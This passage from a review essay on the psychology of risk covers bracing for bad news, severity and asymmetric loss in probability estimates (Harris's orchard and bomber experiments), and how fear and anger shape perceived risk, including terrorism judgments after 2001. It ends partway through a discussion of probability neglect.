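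Deliberately aiming low can backfire. In *On Averting Negative Emotion*, Cho and Cho (2018) gave people false feedback and found that those who set low goals to manage their expectations could end up more disappointed than those who set high ones. Reminding them of their original goals when they got the feedback prevented this. The result fits Golub and colleagues' suspicion about memory, since a low expectation can't reduce disappointment if the person no longer compares the outcome with it.

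### Feeling bad in advance

Judging a bad result likely is different from feeling bad about it. A student may calmly expect to fail, or expect to pass and still feel sick with worry. Feeling bad might offer protection of its own if bad news worsens people's mood less when they already feel bad.

*Ready for the Worst?* (Kalokerinos, Moeck and colleagues, 2022) found no such protection. The researchers sent 101 first-year students in Belgium ten short surveys a day for nine days around the release of their exam grades. Students who failed many exams could lose their place at the university, and 79% failed at least one. Yet three days before the release, the students forecast an average grade of 9.94 out of 20, almost exactly the actual average of 9.88.

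Students who felt worse just before the release also felt worse just after it and felt worse about the grades five months later, though not at the end of the nine days. The researchers adjusted for the number of exams each student passed, how important the grades were to them and how negative they usually felt. Adjusting for how many exams they had expected to pass made no difference, so low expectations don't explain the result. The link with the immediate reaction was less secure. When the researchers measured negative feeling with other combinations of emotions, that link was significant in 62% of the combinations, compared with 92% for the link five months later.

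The second study involved 73 people who had to give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of judges. They learned about it only that morning, so the researchers could record their ordinary mood the day before. In the laboratory questionnaires, people who felt worse immediately before the task also tended to feel worse immediately after it. The phone surveys showed no relationship. Neither study suggested that dread had softened the experience. *It's Gonna Be a Stressful Day!*, a study of daily life, found something similar, in that stress was associated with more negative feeling when people had expected a stressful day.

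None of these researchers randomly assigned people to feel dread, so we can't conclude that dread *causes* worse reactions. Some students may have had reasons for dread that the adjustments missed. But if dread strongly protected people, it would be surprising for those who felt more of it to react worse.

People can also prepare for bad news without expecting it. *Silver linings playbook* (Warren, 2021) describes four studies by Rankin and Sweeny on looking for the good side of bad news before it arrives. In one, the researchers told 293 students they would be tested for exposure to environmental toxins, and asked some to think of good things that might come from a high reading. They then assigned the readings at random. Across the four studies, people who looked more for the good side of bad news were more content during the wait and felt less negative emotion afterwards, and doing so didn't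 spoil good news. In decision-theory terms, they had made the bad outcome less bad without having to change their estimate of its probability.

### Waiting for chemistry grades

To find out whether bracing works, researchers need to measure a person's forecast twice before the news and their feelings several times after it. Villano, Kraus and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Causes and Consequences of Drifting Expectations* with 625 students in university chemistry courses that each had four or five midterm exams.

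Within half an hour of an exam, students received a text message asking what mark they expected, from 0 to 100. Two to four days later, another message said that the grades would be ready in two hours and fifteen minutes. When the time was up, students had to forecast their mark again before they could see it. They also reported how upset, irritable and anxious they felt during the wait and for up to 12 hours after seeing the mark.

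The researchers collected 2,695 pairs of forecasts. Students left their forecast unchanged in 45% of cases, lowered it in 43% and raised it in 12%. The average change was a small drop of 2.74 points.

Some students probably compared answers with friends during those days. Villano and colleagues doubt that this explains the drop, because new information should raise forecasts as well as lower them. That argument works only if the first forecasts were about right. If students start out too optimistic, accurate information will mostly lower their forecasts. The researchers calculated prediction errors from the first forecast only, so their results don't show whether the second forecasts were too low or just more realistic. They also collected only two forecasts per exam, so they couldn't tell whether students lowered their forecasts at the last minute or days earlier.

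#### Uncertainty and dread

Students lowered their forecasts more at the first exam of the term than at later ones. They also lowered them more if they were less confident in their first forecast or felt worse during the final wait. But these effects were small. A student whose negative feelings were 50 points higher on the 100-point scale would lower her forecast by only about one extra point.

Of the influences tested, the previous exam had the most effect on how much students changed their forecasts. A student whose last mark had been 10 points below her forecast lowered her next forecast by about 1.2 points more than a student who had predicted her last mark correctly. When the researchers tested the influences together, the previous prediction error accounted for about 6% of the variation in how much forecasts changed, and negative feelings accounted for 0.3%.

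Villano and colleagues interpret the effect of the previous exam as a response to uncertainty, because students learn from a surprise that they can't predict their marks well. But they could learn this equally from a pleasant surprise, and the largest drops in forecasts followed unpleasant ones. A student who overestimated her last mark has an ordinary reason to lower her next forecast, and she may simply remember that error when she is about to see the result. If so, the information account explains much of what looks like bracing, and dread has little to do with it.

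#### Brief relief

Lowering a forecast was associated with feeling better afterwards. In the first hour after seeing their mark, students who had lowered their forecast felt less bad than students who had raised theirs, as long as the mark was no more than about 11 points below their first forecast. When the mark was further below, there was no detectable benefit. Eight to twelve hours after seeing the mark, the benefit remained only for students who had done much better than they first expected.

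This partly supports decision affect theory, but not the simple version in which lowering expectations helps equally whatever the mark. Bracing seems not to help when the mark is bad, which is the outcome people brace for. The comparison was also only between students who lowered their forecasts and students who raised them, leaving out the largest group, who didn't change theirs. Part of the apparent benefit of bracing could therefore reflect harm to the students who got their hopes up at the last minute.

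#### Learning from mistakes

People normally use prediction errors to improve their forecasts. A student who expects 80 and gets 70 learns that she tends to guess about 10 points too high. But if she has already lowered her forecast to 70 by the time she sees the mark, she may not notice that her first guess was too high.

Students who lowered their forecasts made less accurate forecasts at the next exam. The effect was small, a little under one point of accuracy for every 10 points they had lowered the forecast. Villano and colleagues suggest that changing a forecast adds noise, making it harder to tell where the error came from. But noise should do as much harm when a student raises her forecast, whereas worse accuracy went with lowering it. The missed surprise would explain that better. It is also possible that students with a poor sense of how they did are more likely both to lose confidence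 and to guess wrong next time, in which case bracing would result from their inaccuracy rather than cause it.

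## Severe outcomes rated as more probable

Bracing for a bad outcome softens the news but does nothing to prevent the outcome. A high estimate of a danger can also be useful in practice, because people are more likely to guard against a danger they think is likely. If this usefulness influences their estimates, people should rate a severe outcome as more probable than a mild one even when they expect no news and have no feelings of their own to protect. This is hard to test with real events, because severe and mild events differ in much more than severity.

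### Why real events are a poor test

Fatal illnesses are rarer than colds, so people who know this will rightly give the fatal illness lower odds, which can hide any effect of its severity. Publicity raises estimates instead. Newspapers cover fires and accidents so heavily that people overestimate how common these events are, and this can happen without dread.

People also tend to overestimate the frequency of rare things. Harris (2009), in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, uses this tendency to explain two findings that look like fearful thinking. In a study from the 1970s, radiographers overestimated the probability that a growth was a malignant tumour rather than a benign cyst or a normal variation. Weather forecasters have overestimated the chance of severe weather. But malignant tumours and severe weather are rare as well as frightening, so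 either property could have caused the errors.

In studies of personal risk, people often rate themselves as less likely than the average person to suffer a misfortune. Harris reports that researchers find no relationship between the size of this gap and the severity of the misfortune once they adjust for other influences, such as whether someone has already experienced the misfortune.

### Poisonous apples and sour apples

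*Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) describes experiments that avoid these problems by using an invented story. Harris's doctoral thesis gives a fuller account and includes experiments that the article leaves out.

In the basic version, online volunteers saw a grid of 2,236 colored cells, each representing an apple tree. Grey trees had delicious apples and yellow trees had bad ones. Some volunteers read that a pesticide had made the bad apples fatally poisonous, and that the farmer's young daughter often picked apples in the orchard despite his warnings. The others read that the bad apples were sour. All estimated the chance that the daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose at random.

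Each volunteer did this for three grids, in which yellow trees made up less than 5%, half, or more than 90% of the orchard. Both groups saw the same grids, which had too many trees to count in a reasonable time, so volunteers had to estimate. If they had also drawn on what they knew about real apples, they should have given the poisonous ones lower odds, since sour apples are far more common.

Volunteers judged the poisonous apples more likely. The researchers found the same result with new volunteers, and again with blue and black grids, different proportions of bad trees, and more closely matched stories in which a pesticide had spoiled both sets of apples.

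Harris then tried a different story, in which a bomber is running out of fuel and must drop its bomb, which could land anywhere inside a circle on a map. The bomb will explode if it lands on the ground but not if it lands in the river. The ground is a crowded city in one version, where all the inhabitants would die, and empty fields in the other. This time severity made no difference. Harris suspected that a grid might make the map easier to judge, so he added one and tried again, with the same result.

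| Experiment | People analyzed | Partial eta squared for severity | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 73 | .09 | Yes |
| Orchard, repeated | 100 | .04 | Yes |
| Orchard, new colors and proportions | 227 | .02 | Yes |
| Bomber | 61 | .001 | No |
| Bomber, with a grid | 110 | .004 | No |

Partial eta squared here is the share of the variation between people's average estimates that severity accounts for, so a value of .02 means 2%. The published statistics imply that poisonous apples raised the average estimate by about 5 percentage points in the original orchard experiment and about 3 in each of the others.

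The effects are small, and the two later orchard results only just reached statistical significance. The original experiment had the largest effect but few participants. Harris excluded 27 of its 100 volunteers for reasons such as ranking the three grids in the wrong order. Still, luck is a less likely explanation for three results in the same direction than for one.

### Whether anyone can still act

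Oddly, the death of one imaginary child raised people's estimates, but the destruction of a city did not. Harris's explanation is that the farmer can still keep his daughter out of the orchard. If someone gives him too low an estimate, he may not bother, and she may die. In the bomber story it is too late to act, so a wrong estimate does no harm.

Chance is another possible explanation. If severity had the same effect in the bomber story as in the repeated orchard experiment, a study with 61 people would detect it only about a third of the time, and one with 110 people a little over half the time. There would be a nearly 30% chance that both studies missed it.

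Harris therefore tested the role of control. He reused the orchard scenario, made the bad apples poisonous in both conditions, and changed only whether the farmer had a choice. Some volunteers read that the farmer was considering an electric fence, which carried a small risk of harming his daughter, and wanted their estimate to help him decide. Others read that he had tried many solutions and had no feasible steps left. Among the 192 people analyzed, estimates were about 3 points higher when the farmer had a decision to make (partial eta squared .03). When he had none, estimates for poisonous apples were similar to the earlier estimates for sour ones.

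A further experiment varied both severity and control. Volunteers estimated the chance that debris from a military training flight would fall on land, which was either a crowded town or uninhabited wasteland. In one version the air force had asked for the estimate while still choosing a training site, and in the other it had no alternative site. Harris predicted higher estimates only when the land was a town and the air force had a choice.

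The average estimates of the 205 people analyzed followed this pattern, and a test designed to detect it was significant. But the usual interaction test of whether control changes the effect of severity was not significant. Severity and control might each have raised the estimates separately, which would also have made them highest for the town with a choice of site. Harris reports that severity had a significant effect when the air force had a choice but not when it didn't. The statistic printed for the significant effect is labeled an F value, but it is too small to be significant if that label is right. It would be significant as a t value, which also fits the study's other figures better.

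The experiments on control are evidence against the idea that dread alone raises an estimate, because the daughter's death is just as dreadful whether or not her father can build a fence. Harris argues that people usually feel more afraid when they have no control, so fear should have raised estimates most when the farmer could do nothing, but he didn't measure fear. Thinking about whether to build a fence might have made volunteers imagine the accident more vividly. People might also mistake their own arousal for a sign of danger, a possibility other experiments have tested.

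The role of control also seems to conflict with the research on bracing, in which people become more pessimistic when they can't influence the outcome. Both findings can hold if pessimism has more than one use. The farmer can use a high estimate to prevent a death, and a student waiting for a grade can use a low forecast to prepare for disappointment. Preventing harm can't explain every severity effect, because in Taylor and Shepperd's experiment with the invented medical condition, students who expected a test result rated the severe version as more likely even though their estimates couldn't change the result.

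### When guessing too low costs more

Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, gives the general explanation that Harris builds on. People who estimate an uncertain quantity know they may be wrong, and being wrong in one direction is often worse than being wrong in the other, which is called asymmetric loss. If a patient underestimates her risk of skin cancer, she may skip the check-ups that would have saved her life. If she overestimates it, she has some unnecessary check-ups. Weber suggests that people start from a best guess and then imagine other values, considering more of the high ones when a low guess would be dangerous.

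People do something similar with prices. In a 1979 study by Birnbaum and Stegner, participants judged the true value of used cars on behalf of either a buyer or a seller. Those judging for a buyer gave more weight to the lower of the available estimates, and those judging for a seller to the higher.

Weber illustrates this with an old Volvo that a mechanic values at $2,300 and an uncle at $1,800. Someone who trusts the mechanic more might give his estimate a weight of 0.7 and the uncle's a weight of 0.3:

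0.7 × $2,300 + 0.3 × $1,800 = $2,150

A buyer who worries about paying too much then subtracts a quarter of the $500 difference between the estimates and arrives at $2,025. A seller who has the same two estimates but worries about receiving too little adds a quarter and arrives at $2,275. They only need to know which mistake would cost them more, and don't have to feel hope or fear about the car.

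#### An example with a probability

Suppose an engineer has to report the chance that a dam will fail, and she is unsure what the risk is. Her belief about the risk *p* follows a Beta(1,9) distribution, which means that the relative plausibility of each value is given by

f(p) = 9(1 − p)⁸

Low risks are the most plausible, but she can't rule out high ones. The mean of this distribution is 10%, and she thinks the risk is equally likely to be above or below the median of 7.4%.

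The town will prepare according to the number she reports. It loses 1 unit in wasted work for each percentage point her report is too high, and 9 units in damage for each point it is too low.

Call her report *r*, and let F(r) be the probability that the true risk is below it. If she raises the report slightly, she adds 1 unit of cost per point when the true risk is below *r*, and saves 9 units per point when it is above. She should keep raising it until the two balance:

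F(r) = 9 × (1 − F(r)), so F(r) = 0.9

Her best report is therefore the 90th percentile of her belief. For this distribution F(r) = 1 − (1 − r)⁹, which gives

r = 1 − 0.1^(1/9) ≈ 22.6%

If she reports 10%, her errors cost the town 34.9 units on average. If she reports 22.6%, they cost 20.3.

If guessing too high were as bad as guessing too low, her best report would be the median, 7.4%. She might therefore report 7.4% for a small leak and 22.6% for a disaster, even if the evidence and her beliefs about the chance of each were the same. The difference would look like a severity effect of about 15 percentage points.

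The gap depends on how unsure she is. If she had ten times as much evidence and her belief followed a Beta(10,90) distribution, the mean would still be 10%, but her best reports would be about 9.7% and 14%. This could help explain why the effects in the orchard were so small, since volunteers could see every tree and had little uncertainty. It also implies that severity should affect estimates more when people know less about the event, but Harris's experiments didn't vary how much people knew.

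#### Bias or sensible report

Whether the engineer's 22.6% is a bias depends on what the number is for. It is too high as an estimate of how likely the dam is to fail, because someone who is unsure about a risk should report the mean of her belief, which here is 10%. But 22.6% is the better number for telling the town how much to prepare, because the town will prepare exactly as much as the number implies.

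If the town treats 22.6% as an ordinary probability, it might multiply that figure by the damage a failure would cause, and so count the severity of the disaster twice, like the homeowner who feared a fire. The engineer could avoid this by reporting 10% and describing the damage separately.

The engineer may also come to believe her own 22.6%. Then she has a biased belief, however useful the number was to the town.

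Asymmetric loss can also lower estimates. If a false alarm does more harm than a missed disaster, people should guess low, and Weber points out that this makes the theory testable. A theory in which dread directly raises probability estimates doesn't predict this reversal, because a harmful false alarm doesn't make the disaster any less dreadful.

### Beliefs or advice to the farmer

The volunteers may not have believed the numbers they reported. Harris divides estimating into gathering evidence, forming a private judgment and reporting it. He rules out an effect on the first stage because the grid stayed in view throughout. People also don't seem to have simply been more careful when a life was at stake. When fewer than 5% of the trees were bad, volunteers who read about sour apples estimated 13% on average, which was already too high, and those who read about poisonous apples gave even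 higher estimates.

Harris thinks the effect is probably on private judgment. He mentions that the volunteers who contacted him afterwards cared only about how accurate they had been, though these volunteers may not be typical. His better evidence comes from a 1999 bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese. Participants played the buyer or seller of a used truck and estimated the price at which the other side would stop bargaining. Their estimates were too favorable to themselves, although the other side never saw them. When they learned the real limits, several participants insisted that their opponents were lying.

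That experiment suggests that people can form beliefs that suit them while bargaining. But their beliefs moved towards what they wanted, so ordinary wishful thinking would explain them just as well as asymmetric loss does.

Harris also describes an alternative explanation, that volunteers may have exaggerated on purpose to persuade the farmer to protect his daughter. This fits his experiments at least as well, because in the stories where severity or control raised estimates, a character asks for the estimate. Under both explanations, people adjust the number because a low one could do harm. None of the experiments paid people for accuracy or compared what they told the farmer with what they would say in private, so they don't show which explanation is right.

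### Probability words

People often hear about risks in words, which leave more room for interpretation than a grid of trees. Weber cites studies in which people took "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%, with most answers around 80%. People also interpret these words in light of what they know, so they take "likely" to mean a higher probability when it describes rain in London than in Cairo.

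In 1990, Weber and Hilton tested whether the severity of an event changes how people interpret phrases such as "slight chance." Most participants took a "slight chance" of gastric disturbances to mean a higher probability than a "slight chance" of skin cancer, presumably because stomach trouble is more common. But participants who considered themselves equally at risk of both took the phrase to mean a higher probability for skin cancer. This is the severity effect, though in an unusual group, since people who think they are as likely to get skin cancer as an upset stomach may have a particular reason to worry about cancer.

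Harris found that, in Weber and Hilton's results, estimates reliably rose with severity only in four scenarios taken from an earlier study. The severe one described life-threatening side effects of a flu shot that the reader was considering, and the milder ones included a wart growing back and a twisted ankle. In the scenarios Weber and Hilton wrote themselves, a doctor at an annual check-up tells the reader that an illness is likely or that there is a slight chance of it. Harris argues that severity mattered only where the reader had a decision to make. This agrees with his own experiments, but he proposed it after seeing the results, and a flu shot differs from a wart in many other ways.

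Another explanation is politeness. A doctor who says that a patient will "possibly" become seriously ill may be expressing doubt or breaking bad news gently. Bonnefon and Villejoubert proposed in 2006 that patients are more likely to suspect gentleness when the illness is severe, and so take "possibly" to mean a higher probability. If so, these patients would be correcting for the doctor's tact, perhaps rightly, rather than showing a bias.

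A 2011 study by Harris and Corner avoids most of these problems. Participants read that a rise in sea level was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". In one version the rise would make an island disappear, and in the other high cliffs protected the island. Participants took the phrase to mean a higher probability when the island would disappear. Both versions described the same rise in sea level, so differences in how common it was can't explain the result. Politeness is also a poor explanation, because the statement wasn't bad news about the reader.

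#### Weather forecasters

In 1996, Fischer and Jungermann reported the opposite pattern for drug side effects, with lower numbers for more severe ones. To check whether severity also affects people who work with risks professionally, psychologists and weather agencies tested 363 forecasters and other weather professionals in Southeast Asia, in experiments published in 2024. Participants read a numerical chance, such as 60–80%, that heavy rain would have a particular impact, and chose a warning from a grid. Its rows ran from "very low" to "high" likelihood, and its columns from minimal to severe impact.

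The columns already showed severity, so participants didn't need to exaggerate the likelihood to convey it. Many still chose a higher-likelihood row for severe impacts than for milder ones with the same numerical chance.

The results by country were inconsistent. In the pilot study, severity raised the likelihood ratings in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. In the main study, it raised them in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines. The email that recruited participants in the Philippines for the main study mistakenly told them the research questions, which may have contributed to the inconsistency. Participants' own severity ratings were positively associated with their likelihood ratings in every country in both studies. But participants gave both ratings with a single click on a grid, so some may simply have tended towards one corner.

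The main study also asked the same professionals to turn warnings back into numerical probabilities. They gave higher probabilities for severe impacts than for minor ones in the same likelihood row, although this difference was also clearer in some countries than in others. Severity can therefore raise an estimate twice, first when a forecaster puts a number into words and again when someone else turns the words back into a number. If both people add a safety margin, the final figure may be higher than either intended.

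Few participants seemed to raise their likelihood ratings for severe outcomes deliberately. When the researchers described two strategies and asked which they would use, 17% to 32% of participants, depending on the country, chose to raise the likelihood for a severe impact. Their answers were unrelated to what they had actually done. The researchers caution that they hadn't designed this part of the study to measure self-awareness well.

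Asymmetric loss is only one possible explanation for the forecasters' choices. Severe floods are rarer than minor ones, so a forecaster may call a 40% chance "high" because it is high *for a severe flood*. False alarms are also expensive. The researchers suggest that forecasters might understate a likelihood to avoid the disruption of a red warning, but they didn't test this.

### Good outcomes on the same grid

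People may have judged the poisonous apples more likely only because more was at stake. If so, they should also judge very good outcomes more likely. Harris tested this in four experiments, using colored grids like those in the orchard study.

In one scenario, the watchmaker Rolex lets its employee of the year pick a box at random. Some of the boxes contain a prize, which is a diamond-encrusted watch worth £9,820 in one version and a paperweight worth £9.99 in the other. Volunteers thought the employee had about the same chance of picking a prize in both versions. In another scenario, scientists search one part of a rainforest for plants that might cure either cancer or cold sores. A separate group had confirmed that the cancer cure was much more desirable, but volunteers didn't think the scientists were more likely to find it. Harris repeated the rainforest experiment with 100 new volunteers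 and again found no effect.

Since the volunteers had nothing to gain from either story, Harris then tested 100 psychology students in the laboratory with a real prize. Each student saw a tin of birdseed with drinking straws sticking out of it, some with black tape on the buried end, and a grid showing the supposed proportion of black straws. Half of the students would win a Mars bar, which lay next to the tin, if they drew a black straw. Their estimates were no higher than those of the students with no prize to win, even when Harris left out people who disliked Mars bars.

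Harris also combined the data from the Rolex and rainforest experiments and calculated that the results were three to eight times as probable if a very good outcome had no effect as under the alternative he specified.

These experiments agree with the earlier finding that people who can see the odds mostly report them, whatever they hope for. But they can't show that bad outcomes have more influence than good ones, because nobody in the stories had a decision to make. The scientists were already searching, and the employee was going to pick a box regardless. Severity didn't change estimates in the bomber story either, where it was also too late to act. Harris suggests a fairer comparison, in which the scientists ask for an estimate before deciding whether to go. He thinks volunteers might then give the cancer cure higher odds, because even a small chance would be worth pursuing.

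Weber expects people to overestimate the probability of very good outcomes as well, because someone who thinks success is unlikely may not try for it. Harris replies that missing a good outcome isn't a loss, since the person is no worse off than before. Under ordinary decision theory, Weber is right. If the scientists stay home because they think the plant is unlikely to be there, and it is there, the world goes without a cure for cancer.

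### Losses against gains

Experiments that compare losses with gains directly have given conflicting results.

In a 1965 study by Pruitt and Hoge, participants watched 24 flashes from two lights and estimated the chance that a particular light would produce the next one. If it did, they would gain or lose up to 50 cents. They gave higher estimates the more they stood to gain, which is wishful thinking. Harris suspects that participants didn't expect to leave an experiment owing money, and so reasonably assumed the researchers had made losses rare.

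Real payments can distort reports in the opposite direction too. In a 1966 experiment by Slovic, participants estimated which of five bags of colored chips they were drawing from, and some of the bags would cost them money. When Slovic also paid for accuracy, some participants deliberately reported a higher probability than they believed for a bag that would cost them money, so that the accuracy payment would offset part of the loss if they were drawing from that bag.

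*Losses loom more likely than gains* (Bilgin, 2012) makes the most direct claim that people judge losses to be more probable. Psychologists have long known that people dislike losing a sum more than they like winning it, and usually attribute this to the loss feeling worse. Bilgin's five experiments suggest that people also think the loss is more likely. Bilgin proposes that a possible loss attracts more attention, which leads people to imagine it, and that imagining it makes it seem more likely. The higher probability estimates for losses also helped explain how willing participants said they would be to take a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing.

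If Bilgin is right, feared outcomes can seem more likely than wished-for ones even when people have no decision to make and expect no news. But people may pay attention to a loss without fearing it. In the gambling experiments that Krizan and Windschitl pooled in 2007, however, probability judgments for good and bad outcomes barely differed on average. People in those experiments could usually see the odds. Imagination may have more influence when they can't, which would reconcile the results, but this needs testing.

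Good things can also seem rare because they are valuable. In *The Value Heuristic in Judgments of Relative Frequency*, Dai, Wertenbroch and Brendl showed 68 students at the Sorbonne 57 pictures of birds and 57 of flowers in random order. After seeing all the pictures, the students tossed a coin to decide whether they would be paid for each bird or each flower. They then estimated how many of each they had seen, with a bonus for accuracy. The table leaves out five students who misunderstood the payment.

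| | Thought there were fewer birds | Thought there were equal numbers | Thought there were fewer flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for birds (32 students) | 21 | 3 | 8 |
| Paid for flowers (31 students) | 12 | 4 | 15 |

Of the 63 students, 36 thought there had been fewer pictures of the kind that would earn them money, and 20 thought there had been more. Because the coin toss came after the pictures, the payment couldn't have affected how closely students looked at them. Dai and colleagues conclude that people use value as a clue to rarity, since valuable things such as diamonds are often rare.

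This makes a wished-for outcome seem less likely even without fear. Harris lists the study, along with a 2008 paper by Mandel, as evidence of pessimism. But the study doesn't compare gains with losses, because the students were paid for one kind of picture and got nothing for the other.

The finding is uncertain. Dai and colleagues found similar results in two further experiments, one with meaningless combinations of letters and the other with portraits of attractive people. However, Kim reports in *Replication data for* that a later attempt to repeat the work failed.

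None of these experiments compares a loss, a gain and a neutral outcome in a story where someone still has to act on the estimate. The orchard example suggests that severity matters most when people have to act on the estimate, as most people who ask for a forecast of something dangerous do.

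## Fear and bodily arousal as causes of higher estimates

People can shift their estimates without being frightened, as when a student lowers her forecast to soften bad news or an engineer raises hers to protect a town. Fear might also change an estimate directly. A frightened person might see the whole world as more dangerous, or she might take her pounding heart as a sign that something is about to happen. Psychologists have tested both ideas, mostly by changing how people feel and then asking them about risks.

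### A sad story and unrelated risks

In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*, Johnson and Tversky (1983) had people read a short newspaper report of a tragic event and then estimate how often various risks and misfortunes occur. Those who read the report gave higher estimates for many of them.

Johnson and Tversky found that a report of a fatal stabbing raised readers' estimates of homicide no more than their estimates of unrelated risks such as natural hazards. It also raised estimates of bankruptcy and divorce. A stabbing report reminds readers of other stabbings, and people tend to think that things they can easily remember are common. If memory explained the effect, estimates of homicide should therefore have risen most, as Johnson and Tversky had expected. A report of a happy event lowered estimates of all these risks by a similar amount.

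A story about a stabbing gives readers no information about floods, so this is good evidence that a feeling can change an estimate without any new information. It is weaker evidence of fearful thinking, because the bad feeling came from the story and not from dread of the outcomes being judged. The feeling may not have been fear, since a story about a death can make people sad without frightening them. The readers also had to guess, whereas people in the card games knew the odds.

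### Fear and anger

Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, Anger, and Risk*, argued that fear raises estimates of risk while anger lowers them, so not every bad mood raises them. People feel uncertain and powerless when afraid, but certain and in control when angry. According to Lerner and Keltner's appraisal-tendency framework, people carry these attitudes over to unrelated judgments, so a frightened person expects things to go wrong and an angry one, much like a happy one, expects to be fine.

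Four studies compared fearful people with angry people. In one, 75 students who had completed questionnaires about how fearful and angry they usually were chose between a safe and a risky program for fighting a disease. In another, 601 students rated how likely they were, compared with other people, to experience events such as marrying someone wealthy or having a heart attack before the age of 50. A third study, with 118 participants, compared people who were unusually high in only one emotion. In the last, the researchers induced fear or anger in the participants. Fearful people made more pessimistic estimates and safer choices than angry people, whose estimates were closer to those of happy people.

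Some of this evidence was weak, with p values of 0.055 and 0.08 against the usual threshold of 0.05. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (2025), Lu, Efendic and Feldman therefore repeated the first three studies as a single online survey of 780 American adults. Reviewers had approved the plan beforehand. Participants rated their chances of experiencing 23 events on a scale from −4 (very much less likely than for similar people) to 4 (very much more likely). The researchers reversed the ratings of bad events so that a higher score always meant more optimism.

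The table, calculated from the published results, shows how much more optimistic, in points, people were if they scored one standard deviation higher on an emotion. The adjusted figures compare people with the same scores for the other emotion and for happiness.

| Events rated | Fear | Fear, adjusted | Anger | Anger, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 events | −0.34 | −0.17 | −0.13 | +0.12 |
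| Good events | −0.24 | −0.16 | +0.08 | +0.36 |
| Bad events | −0.42 | −0.18 | −0.33 | −0.11 |

Fearful people were more pessimistic about both good and bad events. The differences are small for a scale of this length, but they hold with and without the adjustment.

The findings about anger are less secure. Angry people were slightly less optimistic than others overall. They became more optimistic only after adjustment for fear, which tends to accompany anger (a correlation of 0.54). Even then, they were optimistic about good events but pessimistic about misfortunes such as cancer or a car accident, as fearful people were. The survey therefore doesn't support the idea that anger and fear have opposite effects on estimates of danger.

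Lu and colleagues also measured hope, which psychologists have described as a pleasant emotion that goes with feelings of uncertainty and lack of control. If those feelings make fearful people pessimistic, they should make hopeful people pessimistic too, at least about events that are neither clearly controllable nor clearly beyond control. But hopeful people were more optimistic, which counts against the framework, though perhaps not by much. The questionnaire was based on a definition of hope as a sense of being able to reach one's goals, so people who score high on it may feel very much in control.

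The survey's most serious limit is that it left out the fourth study, the only one in which the researchers induced the emotions. It therefore can't show that fear made people pessimistic. A man with a weak heart, for example, may be both fearful and right about his risk of a heart attack.

### Terrorism after September 11

Most people have no strong feelings about the misfortunes in such questionnaires, but terrorism was different in November 2001. That month, researchers questioned a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans, aged 13 to 88, through internet-connected televisions in their homes. In a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Security Perception* (2008), the researchers explain that they had run pilot tests to find news clips about the September 11 attacks that made viewers afraid and others that made them angry. They then assigned people to one kind or the other.

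Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) report in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* that fear raised people's estimates of risk and led them to plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. The pattern was the same for people who were already afraid or angry. Men gave lower estimates than women, and differences in emotion statistically accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap.

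A frightening news clip about terrorism might also give viewers information that justifies a higher estimate of the risk. The researchers could partly check this because they had also asked about everyday risks, such as catching flu. The clips changed those estimates too, even though viewers had learned nothing about those risks. The experiment compared frightened people with angry ones, so the difference could come from fear raising estimates, anger lowering them, or both. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed to show some people a clip that left them calm.

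People who lived close to the attacks probably had both more fear and more reason for it. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) analyzed the same sample's answers about the next 12 months. People within 100 miles of the World Trade Center gave higher probabilities for terror-related events, such as being injured in an attack, but not for routine risks, such as being the victim of a violent crime other than terrorism. If they had been more anxious and their anxiety had affected their estimates of unrelated risks, as seems to have happened with Johnson and Tversky's readers, they should have rated the routine risks higher too. They may instead have reasoned that terrorists would attack New York again.

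According to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003), people who were mainly angry rated further terrorist attacks as less likely than people who were mainly afraid did, but supported tougher policies. So we can't infer how likely a person thinks an attack is from the policy she favors.

The researchers questioned members of the sample again in late 2002. *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005) reports that inducing fear again raised estimates and inducing anger again lowered them. The emotions also changed how great people thought the danger had been a year earlier. People's estimates had changed over the year in ways that fitted their own experiences, but they misremembered what they had said in 2001, and an attempt to help them recover their earlier perspective failed. In a release published by Medical News Today (2005), lead author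 Baruch Fischhoff advised officials to consult historical records instead of their memories. He also warned that officials who get angry may overestimate the chance that anti-terror programs will succeed.

The follow-up makes it less likely that the 2001 result was a fluke, but much the same team studied the same sample, so it isn't an independent replication. The evidence that fear itself raises estimates therefore comes mainly from one group of researchers. The large independent replication tested only whether fearful people are pessimistic.

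### Ignoring the odds

A frightened person can overreact to a danger without overestimating it. Legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses "probability neglect" for cases where people respond to how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, use a 2001 study by Rottenstreich and Hsee to illustrate how fear can make people neglect probability. Participants imagined an experiment that might give them a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median payment was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%, so people would pay only 1.43 times as much to avoid a risk 99 times as high. When the threat was a $20 penalty instead, they would pay 18 times as much to avoid the higher risk.

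The researchers stated the odds, so these payments don't measure what participants believed the odds to be. Inferring beliefs from them would give badly wrong answers. A person who pays $10 to avoid a 99% chance of a shock values avoiding a certain shock at about $10.10. If other people value it equally, a $7 payment would imply that they believed the chance of a shock was about 69%, but the people who offered $7 had just read that it was 1%.

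Strong emotion may not be the only reason for the difference between shocks and money. Each participant saw only one of the two probabilities. People can work out roughly what a 1% chance of losing $20 is worth, but few know what they would pay to avoid a shock, so participants may have named a modest sum for the shock whatever the odds.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked 67 Harvard law students how much they would pay to remove arsenic from drinking water and so eliminate a small risk of cancer. Some students read only that the risk was of cancer, while others read a gruesome description of how the cancer kills.

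| Average payment to eliminate the risk | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $211 |

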